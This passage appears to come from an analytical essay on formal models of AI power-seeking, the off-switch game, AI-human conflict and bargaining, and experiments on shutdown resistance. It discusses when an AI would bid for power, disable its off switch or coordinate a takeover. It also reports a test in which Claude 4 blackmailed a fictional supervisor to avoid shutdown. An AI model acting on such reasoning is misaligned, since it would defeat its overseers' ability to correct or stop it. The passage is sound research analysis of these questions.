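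Tarsney's random agent maximizes expected utility and chooses at random when options tie. He assumes less about its goals than Gallow does, and doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent. He assumes that swapping the utilities of some outcomes gives a utility function as probable as the original, that every range of possible utility functions has some chance of occurring, and that the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes.

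When this agent chooses between two branches, one of which ranks higher in power, there are three grades of convergence:

- Weak: the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked branch as the other.
- Strict: it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked branch.
- Absolute: it chooses the higher-ranked branch with probability 1.

To count, the result has to hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions.

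### Four definitions of power

Tarsney compares the lotteries available on the two branches in four ways, and the grade of convergence depends on which one we use.

| Definition | A gives more power than B if | Weak | Strict | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interiority | A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
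| Permuted inclusion | A offers a relabelled copy of everything B offers, and more | Yes | No | No |
| Permuted interiority | A's lotteries extend beyond such a copy in every direction | Yes | Yes | No |

When A includes every lottery in B, the agent's favourite lottery in B is also available in A, so A is never worse. Suppose A also offers a lottery that B doesn't. Because the agent can mix its strategies at random, B's lotteries form a convex set, so by the separating hyperplane theorem some utility function ranks the extra lottery above all of them. Slightly different utility functions do the same, so a random agent has some chance of having one of them and preferring A. With any other utility function, it either prefers A or is indifferent and tosses a coin. It is therefore more likely to choose A than B.

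If B lies in the interior of A, then A contains the agent's favourite lottery in B and every lottery that differs from it only slightly. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, one of these nearby lotteries must be better than the favourite, because the agent can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

For example, suppose B gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third, while A lets the agent set each probability anywhere from 30 to 40 per cent. An agent that gives the first outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0 has an expected utility of about 0.33 from B and up to 0.40 from A.

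Tarsney points out that an agent that strictly prefers A will also accept some risk to get it. But that risk may be small. In the example, the agent that wants only the first outcome would accept up to about a 17 per cent chance of getting something it considers worthless instead of A. An agent that is equally happy with two of the three outcomes gets 0.70 from A and 0.67 from B, so it would accept less than a 5 per cent chance. Even absolute convergence therefore doesn't mean that agents will give up much to get power.

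Real options rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because nearly every choice rules something out. Tarsney therefore also allows us to relabel outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues swap rewards, but relabelling weakens the result. In his counterexample, going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down counts as more powerful. But agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up, and agents with the opposite preference go down. The two preferences are equally likely, so agents are as likely to go up as down.

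Tarsney thinks his results partly vindicate several items on Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never reduces the lotteries available, since the agent can ignore it. More money, energy or computing power can help an agent with almost anything it attempts.

He acknowledges that all this involves some idealization, but the claim about survival seems to need more than he suggests when other agents are watching. Operators who discover that a system has resisted shutdown won't behave as if it had shut down, even if it then does nothing. They may search for copies, warn other companies or abandon the project, so the surviving agent can't always get what it would have got by accepting shutdown.

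### Options that no ranking can order

Because agents can want different kinds of power, Tarsney proves, no single measure of power can rank every pair of options so that a random agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one.

His proof uses two options. With ten possible outcomes, for example, the first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and face equal chances of the other nine. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, while each of the others has a probability of 1/12.

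An agent that is easy to please gives nine outcomes a utility of 1 and one a utility of 0. It gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the bad outcome, compared with 11/12 by promoting a good one. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. It gets 1/9 by ruling out one of the others, but 3/12 by promoting its favourite. If nearly all random agents are easy to please, nearly all choose to rule out an outcome, and if nearly all are hard to please, nearly all choose to promote one. Both distributions can satisfy Tarsney's conditions, so a ranking that holds for every distribution satisfying them can't place either option above the other.

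The difficulty largely disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever it wants. Absolute power is probably unattainable, but expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

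Agents may still not be willing to risk much for power. In the example with ten outcomes, the agent that is easy to please already gets a utility of 1 by ruling out what it dislikes, so it would accept no risk to gain absolute power. The agent that is hard to please has only 0.25 and would accept up to a 75 per cent chance of an outcome it considers worthless. Tarsney makes corresponding exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power has major drawbacks. If future AI systems live in a world of many competing agents, as people do now, he thinks we may learn relatively little about their behaviour from the fact that power is a convergent goal.

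### A bid for power

Tarsney thinks the most interesting calculation would be how often an agent would seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for it. He leaves this for later work because it would require well-justified assumptions about the agent's goals and how bad failure would be. A made-up example can at least show which assumptions matter.

In a simple model, an agent can accept the status quo or bid for power. The bid gives the agent its best outcome, worth a utility of 1, with probability p, and otherwise its worst, worth 0. The bid's expected utility is therefore p, so the agent bids if it values the status quo at less than p. If the utility of the status quo is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across agents, a fraction p of them bid. When p is 0.01, 1 per cent of agents bid, and when p is 0.99, 99 per cent do, although their goals are the same in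 both cases.

The probability that a randomly chosen agent both bids and succeeds is p², which is 0.01 per cent when p is 0.01, 1 per cent when p is 0.1, and 98 per cent when p is 0.99. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, similarly argues that AI systems that might be able to threaten humanity but couldn't be confident of winning are less dangerous than very powerful ones, because they are less likely to succeed and have less reason to start a conflict.

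The example assumes that success is the agent's best possible outcome and failure its worst, and that agents' attitudes to the status quo are evenly spread. It also assumes that each agent knows p, can try only once and doesn't mind what it has to do. The next table changes some of these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Share that bids at p = 0.01 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
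| None | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Success is worth only 0.5 | 0.5% | 25% | 49.5% |
| The status quo is worth between 0.8 and 1 | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Failure leaves the agent 99% of what the status quo is worth | 50% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| The utility of failure is random, from 0 to 1 | 50.5% | 75% | 99.5% |

When an attempt to gain power is unlikely to succeed, whether it is worth making depends almost entirely on how bad failure is. An agent that would lose only a hundredth of what it has by failing may as well try, even at odds of a hundred to one against. An AI system might be in this position if it expects its operators to overlook a failed attempt or treat it as a glitch.

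In the last row, which is closest to the random agents in the formal models, half the agents make an almost hopeless bid for power because they happen to prefer the consequences of failure to the status quo. Real systems are unlikely to prefer being caught and retrained. Drawing goals at random is therefore particularly misleading here, because it ignores that people can choose penalties the system would want to avoid.

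### Two agents in a maze

In the example, p is a fixed number, but in reality it depends on what everyone else does. One agent's power, in Tarsney's sense, doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all defer to any suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But when people want different things and won't defer to each other, one can usually gain power only if another loses some.

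Stavrianos, working with Turner, tried to formalize the intuition that sufficiently advanced agents would fight over resources. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) later measured conflict in simulations of a "human" and an "AI" in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*. The two agents move around a maze of 31 cells. The human first learns the best policy for each of many random goals while the AI moves randomly. Harris and Suo then freeze the human's policy and let the AI learn the best response to it. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed.

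The two agents' goals are unrelated. Harris and Suo used a two-agent version of Turner's measure to calculate both agents' POWER for each pair of positions. They then calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across those pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean the same positions are good for both agents, and a correlation of −1 would mean whatever is better for one is worse for the other.

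| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although neither agent aims to harm the other. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". In an earlier experiment on a three-by-three grid, the correlation was about −0.5 for unrelated goals, and it rose to zero only once the correlation between the agents' goals reached about 0.2.

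Blocking reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, because both did better when they kept out of each other's way, but it increased conflict between far-sighted agents. The AI had the most POWER when it was positioned to trap the human in the maze's dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose above roughly 0.9.

Part of this conflict comes from how Harris and Suo describe goals. They give each agent an independent random reward for every *pair* of positions, so the human's rewards change arbitrarily whenever the AI moves. If each agent cared only about its own position and they could share cells, neither would affect the other, and the correlation would be zero. Even the trap may depend on this choice, since an AI that cared only about its own position would have little reason to guard a corridor.

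The human in the maze also never adapts to the AI's strategy, and can't retaliate, form an alliance or offer a deal. Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. The findings show that unrelated goals can lead to conflict over positions, but we can't infer from them how often this would happen between people and a superintelligence.

### Why an AI might prefer not to fight

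*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that, for most final goals, disempowering humanity would have expected costs as well as benefits, and that an AI system might find a more direct way to get what it wants than acquiring power first. The paper still takes the argument for a takeover seriously, and holds that we would need extensive empirical evidence to settle the question.

One drawback of seizing power is the loss of trade. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a superintelligence decides whether to trade with people or steal from them. It is misaligned, wants more goods and is stronger than people are, but its treatment of them still depends on its incentives. A patient superintelligence may have to pay in advance for goods it would otherwise steal. This might happen if people stop producing anything they expect to lose, such as next year's crop after a thief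 takes this year's harvest.

Trade can be worthwhile even for an AI that is better than people at everything. If an AI can check ten proofs or repair two machines in an hour, and a person can check one proof or repair one machine, the AI gives up five proof checks for each repair it makes. It therefore gains if a person will do a repair in exchange for fewer than five proof checks. The economics writer Noah Smith argues on similar grounds that most people could keep well-paid jobs, because the total amount of AI is limited.

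But this argument compares trading with people only to leaving them alone. An AI that could take their land and electricity to build more computers would have a third option, and it would have reason to trade only if trade were worth more than that.

Retaliation is another cost, but it doesn't always deter. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes an agent that earns a reward r at every step and faces a probability of shutdown at every step, which we can call q. If it puts up with this risk, its expected total reward is

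r + r × γ(1 − q) + r × γ²(1 − q)² + … = r/(1 − γ(1 − q))

The agent can also confront people, for a one-time penalty of C. If confrontation always works and permanently removes the risk of shutdown, the agent's total discounted reward is r/(1 − γ) − C.

With r = 1, q = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, accepting the risk is worth about 50 and confrontation is worth 100 − C, so the agent fights if the cost C is below about 50. A less far-sighted agent, with γ = 0.9, fights only if the cost is below about 0.8. If the risk of shutdown rises to 10 per cent per step, the far-sighted agent fights if the cost is below about 91. A threat of shutdown therefore deters the agent only if it can avoid shutdown by cooperating; otherwise, the threat gives it a stronger reason to fight.

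### Do the costs shrink as AI becomes more capable?

A natural reply is that these costs matter only while people and AI systems are fairly evenly matched. A much more capable AI is more likely to win a conflict, is less vulnerable to retaliation and depends less on human labour.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies bargaining theory to the problem. In its model, people can influence an AI through the resources they provide, such as labour and chips, and through the losses they can impose. A standard solution, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, measured from what each would have if they stopped cooperating.

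For instance, suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide. If cooperation ended, each side would secure 30 and the conflict would destroy the other 40. The Nash agreement then gives each side 50. If the AI could instead secure 90 without an agreement and people nothing, the agreement gives the AI 95 and people 5. If the AI could secure 99, people get 0.5.

The AI does better by agreeing than by fighting in all of these cases, because fighting always destroys something. But people receive less and less for keeping the peace, and a share of half a unit may not be enough to live on. The calculation also assumes that both sides keep the agreement, but an AI that grows stronger every year could demand new terms each time.

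The reply seems right about the deterrents that depend on human strength, but it is less convincing about two other costs. Becoming better at lying or killing doesn't by itself weaken an AI's objections to doing so. And if several companies have powerful systems, one AI can be far ahead of people without being far ahead of its rivals. The relevant gap in the example of the bid is between one AI and everything that might oppose it, including other AI systems. Those systems might not be defending people, however, and could reach an agreement among themselves that leaves people out.

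### What the simple models omit

In a later essay, Carlsmith says that writers, including himself in some earlier work, often leave the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. He lists the conditions under which an AI would seek power in the way people fear. Some concern the AI and its motives, and the rest concern the choice between its best "rogue" option and its best alternative.

He illustrates the choice with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about 10 million dollars, but she would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how satisfied she is with her job, how much she would want the money under those conditions, how much she objects to lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid being caught.

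We can use Carlsmith's conditions as a checklist for the models.

| Condition for seeking power | How the simple models treat it | Likely effect on their predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts on plans, and considers plans to seize power | It considers every option | Too much power-seeking |
| It carries out the plans it makes | It always does | Too much |
| It cares about outcomes far enough ahead to use the power | Many results are about far-sighted agents | Too much for agents with short tasks |
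| Its best alternative is not good enough | The alternative has a random value, or is shutdown | Too much if people make cooperation rewarding, too little if they make it unpleasant |
| It values what success would bring | Extra options are intact and ready to use | Too much if a takeover would damage the world or the agent would have to share it |
| It doesn't object strongly to the means | Goals about states ignore the means | Too much if it has learned to object |
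| It is likely to succeed, or can tolerate failure | Power is free, and nobody resists | Too much |

An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into more computers, even if they would help. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking, though helping a company grow over five years might encourage it.

Tarsney gives a reason to think that an agent's objections to the means of gaining power matter less. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should treat intrinsic attraction to power and intrinsic aversion to it as equally likely. The two would cancel out on average, and random agents might still lean towards power, though no longer with certainty. This is right for random goals, but developers who train systems not to deceive or hack are trying to make aversion more common than attraction. To the extent that they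 succeed, the models overestimate power-seeking.

Other omissions make the models predict too little power-seeking. Carlsmith acknowledges, for example, that an AI might come to value power for its own sake. Single-agent models also leave out allies, who can raise the chance of success as easily as rivals can lower it. Several systems might cooperate in an attempt to gain power that none of them would make alone.

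### When success is almost certain

Most of the conditions on the checklist concern costs, and Carlsmith explains why earlier writers could neglect them. They often imagined a superintelligence with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. If such an AI could take over very easily and in many ways, it would have no reason to worry about failure, and it could probably find a way to take over that it didn't object to. It would therefore take over if it saw even a small advantage in it. This is Tarsney's case of near-absolute power, with a p close to 1.

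Costless power is therefore best treated as what Musgrave calls a domain assumption. It could be roughly true of a superintelligence with such an advantage, but we shouldn't apply it to every superintelligence. Carlsmith adds that even within this domain, an AI with a long list of objections might reject most routes to a takeover, if developers had good enough control over what it objects to.

He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage if AI capabilities rose extremely fast. But somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist when it arrived, and people could have used them to improve computer security and to monitor the new system. Competitors' systems would also be improving.

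If no single AI could take over alone, a takeover would require several to act. Carlsmith says anyone who predicts a coordinated takeover must explain why the systems would be able to coordinate, why it would be in their interest when they might have to share the result, and why they wouldn't make a deal that included people. If the systems instead went rogue separately, we would need to know why they did so too close together for people to respond to the earliest cases.

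If a takeover needs several systems to cooperate, the chance that they are all willing depends on how similar they are. If it needs ten systems and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of being willing, the chance that all ten are willing is about one in a thousand. If they are copies with the same goal, it could be as high as 50 per cent. Copies might not cooperate if each wanted power only for itself, but their willingness would still be highly correlated.

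Carlsmith thinks we may well be able to prevent any single AI from gaining a decisive advantage. He is less optimistic that we can avoid depending on the combined choices of many AI systems, because restraining a superintelligence would probably require other systems that are nearly as capable, and those systems might have their own reasons to help it.

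## Are toy models that predict safe behaviour any more reliable?

Adding costs and rivals to the power-seeking models mostly weakens their predictions, which suggests that those models err towards alarm. Simple models of AI can also err towards reassurance. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known reassuring model, in which a robot has a positive reason to let a human switch it off.

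### A robot that would rather ask

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering one particular act. Its goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know whether the act would be good for her. She does know, though she can't write her preferences down completely enough to program them into the robot. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act: it goes ahead without giving the human a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling its off switch.
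- Switch off: it shuts itself down, which is worth 0.
- Defer: it tells the human what it plans to do and waits. She can then let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks the act is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4. Acting then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot defers, the human allows the act when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. Deferring therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot defers.

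Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the human always makes the right choice. Where U is the value of the act, deferring beats the robot's next best option by

Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}

The first term is the benefit the robot would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. Here they are 6 and 4, so Δ, the smaller of the two, is 4. Δ is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the act is good still defers, although it gains only 0.1.

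The reasoning is the same as for free information, which never makes a rational agent expect to do worse. This reasoning depends on the human's choice being informative. If lightning hit the off switch half the time regardless of the act's value, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act.

This also explains why the robot differs from the agents in the power-seeking theorems. In a Markov decision process, an agent that can't learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of the possible reward functions. The off-switch game adds a person whose decisions are evidence about what the agent should do.

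### What if the human makes mistakes?

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. The robot gets the benefit of a good act only if she correctly allows it, and it does harm if she wrongly allows a bad one. Deferring is therefore worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

Deferring is worth more to the robot than acting, which is worth 2, only if the human's error rate, e, is below 0.4. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 5 and the robot still asks. If she errs half the time, deferring is worth 1 and the robot disables the switch.

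The error rate that the robot will tolerate also depends on how confident it is.

| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Robot defers if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

When the possible benefit and harm are equally large, the robot defers only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. As it learns more about what the human wants, it tolerates fewer human mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty left has reason to defer only to a human who never errs. They accept that a robot should sometimes override people, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and the toddler wants to switch it off.

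"The Off-Switch Game" also considers a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows an act worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. If β is 10, she errs about 27 per cent of the time when the act is worth 10 or −10, but only about 12 per cent when it is worth 20 or −20. In our example, deferring to her is worth about 3.3, so the robot still asks.

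Later work has considered more kinds of human error. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive the value of deferring for any beliefs about the act and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) tries several models of limited rationality and finds that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. This is useful robustness analysis because it shows that the role of uncertainty doesn't depend on one formula for human error. But it doesn't test whether the robot will actually have the right goal and accurate beliefs.

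A robot can misunderstand a human even if she is never wrong. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses a robot called Rob that might book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But if Rob mishears her "yes" or "no" 2 per cent of the time, obeying what it hears is worth only about 39.7, which is less than booking without asking.

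Rob would lose nothing by listening, but it wouldn't always obey. After hearing a "no", it would be about 84 per cent sure that Alice had really said it, but it would book the hotel anyway, because she would lose only 5 on average if she disliked it but gain 45 if she liked it.

Neth also doubts that every advanced agent would want to ask. The theorem about free information assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that cares especially about the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. A physical system that understands its own limits should allow for some chance that it will update incorrectly.

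### What if the robot is wrong about the human?

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) drops the assumption that the robot's model of the human is correct. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the wider family of models in which a robot learns what a person wants by observing her actions. An incorrigible robot resists correction or shutdown.

In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe act worth 1 or a risky one. Depending on what the human wants, the risky act is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to her. But in 10 per cent of cases a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot calculates these values as 2 and 54. It doesn't know that its program might contain an error.

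The faulty robot takes the risky act whatever the human tells it, and adding an off switch doesn't help. The robot thinks the act is good for the human whichever possibility is true, so it treats an order to stop as a random mistake. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and the act is worth −50, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she loses on average whatever orders she gives.

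The original theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the robot's probabilities for what the human wants are correct, given its evidence. The faulty robot's probabilities are wrong, and more evidence won't correct them. A robot can also be wrong about how reliable the human is. In our earlier example, suppose the human errs 5 per cent of the time but the robot believes she errs 45 per cent of the time. The robot values deferring at 1.5, so it acts instead and gets 2 on average, when deferring would have been worth 5.5.

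Carey's more general complaint is that people need an off switch most when something else has already failed. We learn little about that situation from a proof that the robot will obey if its programmers have made no serious mistakes. This seems to me the most serious objection to relying on the game, because those are the cases people would build the switch for.

Carey also tries forcing the robot to stop on command. The human can then order the safe act and stop any robot that takes the risky one, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot avoids the point where the switch works if it can find a route around it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. Compensating it for exactly what it expects to lose works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off, for example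 by giving it spare parts from the switch.

A related problem arises if the robot can learn what the human wants in some other way. Suppose she errs 10 per cent of the time, so that deferring to her is worth 5. If the robot could disable the switch, find out for certain what she wants and then decide, it would get 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this incentive. The incentive is harmless if the robot learns the truth, but dangerous if the robot has an error like the one in Carey's example.

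Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about this between Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI might wrongly conclude that people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour. It would still be uncertain about the colour, but it would rather resist shutdown, find out the colour and make the paperclips than let people stop it.

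Russell answered that this could happen only if the designers had given zero probability to everything else that people might want. He added that an AI with a very slightly wrong idea of our preferences could still give us at least 99.9 per cent of what a perfect one would. Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up far from human values. Russell is right that a robot can keep learning from us if it gives some probability to our true preferences. But the game can't show that designers will include those preferences among the possibilities, because it assumes that they have.

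### What if each side knows something the other doesn't?

In the original game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side private information. In their main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

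| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the human can't tell from the question which code it has. The human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average result is 1.

The human and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When it asks, she can infer that the code is modern, so she can refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average result is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses the human half the time, although she is perfectly rational and they want exactly the same thing.

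If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself, and the average result would be 2. But giving the human only some of the information she lacks can make the assistant ask less often. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, the assistant always asks when the human knows only the first digit of her version number, but asks about only one of two types of code when she knows the full number. Her extra knowledge lets her use the question to rule out the single worst combination, and the average result rises from 1 to 4/3.

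Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer to the human if she knows everything relevant that it knows. If the assistant knows everything relevant that she knows, it never needs to defer. A superintelligence would probably know a great deal that people didn't, so its situation would be much further from the original game than a simple household robot's.

However, avoiding human control isn't always harmful. Unlike Carey's faulty robot, which does something terrible, this assistant gets the human a better result than she would get by approving everything. Garber and colleagues say that the payoffs might not capture all her preferences, so she might still want the assistant to ask. They also leave open how often situations like these occur in real life.

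### What did the model's inventors claim?

Defenders can say that many of these results don't contradict the original paper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a deliberately simple stand-in for more complicated situations. They analyse human error and list repeated decisions and mistaken models as future work. In a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), one of that essay's authors says that, as far as they know, CIRL's inventors never believed it would keep a robot corrigible under Carey's assumptions.

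This reply works if the game is only meant to show that an agent can pursue a goal without resisting being switched off. Some people had thought this was impossible, and the game is a counterexample. None of the later variants changes that. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude that giving machines an appropriate level of uncertainty "leads to safer designs", and they expect their main insights to generalize. Whether they are right depends heavily on what happens when the game's assumptions change.

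Freedman and Gleave show how easily the result can change. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot proposes an act worth −1. When the human tells it to shut down, the robot infers that the act was bad. But another act might be worth +1 in each of the 99 remaining rounds, so the robot stays on and proposes that one next. If the human can also answer "wait", the robot obeys an order to shut down, because the order now means that no other act is worth trying.

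In most of their examples, the robot that disobeys pauses or asks again and doesn't carry out the act the human has just rejected. So a weaker prediction, that the robot won't do what she has vetoed, may still hold under some changes that make the shutdown prediction fail, although it doesn't hold under Carey's sign error.

### Reversals in both directions

The off-switch game shows that adding one feature to a model can reverse an alarming result. An agent that would otherwise avoid shutdown can have reason to accept it once a person's decision gives it information about its goal. But if that person is wrong too often, the agent has reason to disable the switch again. Each of these changes reverses the prediction while making the model more realistic. We therefore can't assume that adding a realistic feature makes a model more accurate, or guess how the next one will change the prediction.

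We should judge both kinds of model by the same standard. Someone who rejects the power-seeking theorems because they leave out the drawbacks of seeking power shouldn't be reassured by a game that leaves out programming errors. Anyone who objects that the game gives its robot the right goal should also ask what justifies the random goals in the theorems.

Not every added feature reverses a result, though. The robot in our first example is still willing to defer if people are wrong about its proposals 10 per cent of the time, but not if they are wrong 50 per cent of the time. To apply the model to a real system, we would need to know how often people are wrong about the system's proposals, how confident the system is, and whether that confidence is justified.

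One advantage of the reassuring model is that engineers can try to make its assumptions true. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates them as principles for building a robot. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. An Astral Codex Ten post expresses doubt that anyone knows how to build this uncertainty into systems based on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Russell replies that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that people can program more directly.

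Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies is more willing to defer but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows when it has more acts to choose from. A company might therefore prefer a more confident robot. Carey instead recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could check thoroughly, and that would work even if the rest of the program contained serious errors. The robot would still need to have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, but its designers could switch it off without first describing human preferences correctly.

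## Do existing AI systems behave as the models predict?

Language models that can use computers already carry out long tasks, and some have resisted shutdown or taken resources without permission. The power-seeking theorems are about what agents with very different goals have in common, so one system misbehaving in one scenario is weak evidence for or against them, even if its behavior resembles what they predict.

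### What would count as a test?

The toy models predict that agents will seek the same means to many unrelated goals, and will do so more often when those means would help them more. Researchers can check both predictions. Other explanations of the same behaviour predict different patterns.

| Explanation | The behaviour should be more common when | It should disappear when |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | the extra power would help more, whatever the goal is | the power would add nothing |
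| Role-play | the scenario resembles a story about a rogue AI | the same choice comes up in ordinary office work |
| Ambiguous instructions | two instructions conflict | the user says which one takes priority |
| A task that plainly calls for more access | this particular task needs the access | the system gets a different task |

The last explanation is the hardest to separate from convergence. An agent may ask for an administrator's password because it needs it to install a program, yet have no use for the password in its next task. To test for convergence, researchers would have to offer the agent the same means while changing its goal. They could test whether usefulness matters by keeping the goal fixed and varying how much the means would help. The experiments below provide more evidence about the effect of usefulness than about convergence across goals.

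### Threats and arguments in invented scenarios

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a 2025 test in which the AI company Anthropic gave its system Claude 4 access to the emails of a fictional firm. Claude could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic ran such scenarios on 16 systems, and some of them used blackmail even when the threat of replacement was their only motive.

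Instrumental reasoning could explain this, since a replaced system can no longer pursue its goals. Role-play could also explain it, since the emails supply the two facts that a thriller would need, and a system that had learned from fiction how such stories continue might write the same threat. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) classifies the study as a high-stakes test with an explicit threat of replacement, and notes that the systems behaved differently depending on whether they thought they were being tested.

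He et al. (2025) built a broader test, a benchmark called InstrumentalEval. Its 76 tasks cover six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, hacking, making copies of oneself and pretending to be aligned. A second language model judges whether each answer contains reasoning of this kind. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow OLMo-3, an openly released system, through its training.

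After OLMo-3 learned from example answers, 25 per cent of its responses contained such reasoning. The share rose to 38 per cent after the system also trained on people's preferences between answers. Its developers then rewarded it for correctly solving problems that a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. The share reached 46 per cent early in this stage but fell to 12 per cent by the end. In a larger version of the system, the share fell from 36 per cent after training on example answers to 22 per cent by the end of the same stage.

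So training a system to succeed at tasks doesn't steadily increase this kind of reasoning, at least when the tasks are short and have checkable answers. The exact figures are less reliable. When Alparslan and colleagues had a second judge score the same answers, the two judges agreed on only 69 per cent of them on average, and on only 55 per cent at the peak. The researchers also cut off every answer at the same length. Reinforcement learning often makes a system reason for longer before answering, so some of the later answers may have been cut off before they reached anything objectionable. The benchmark also measures what systems write rather than the actions that the toy models describe.

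### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

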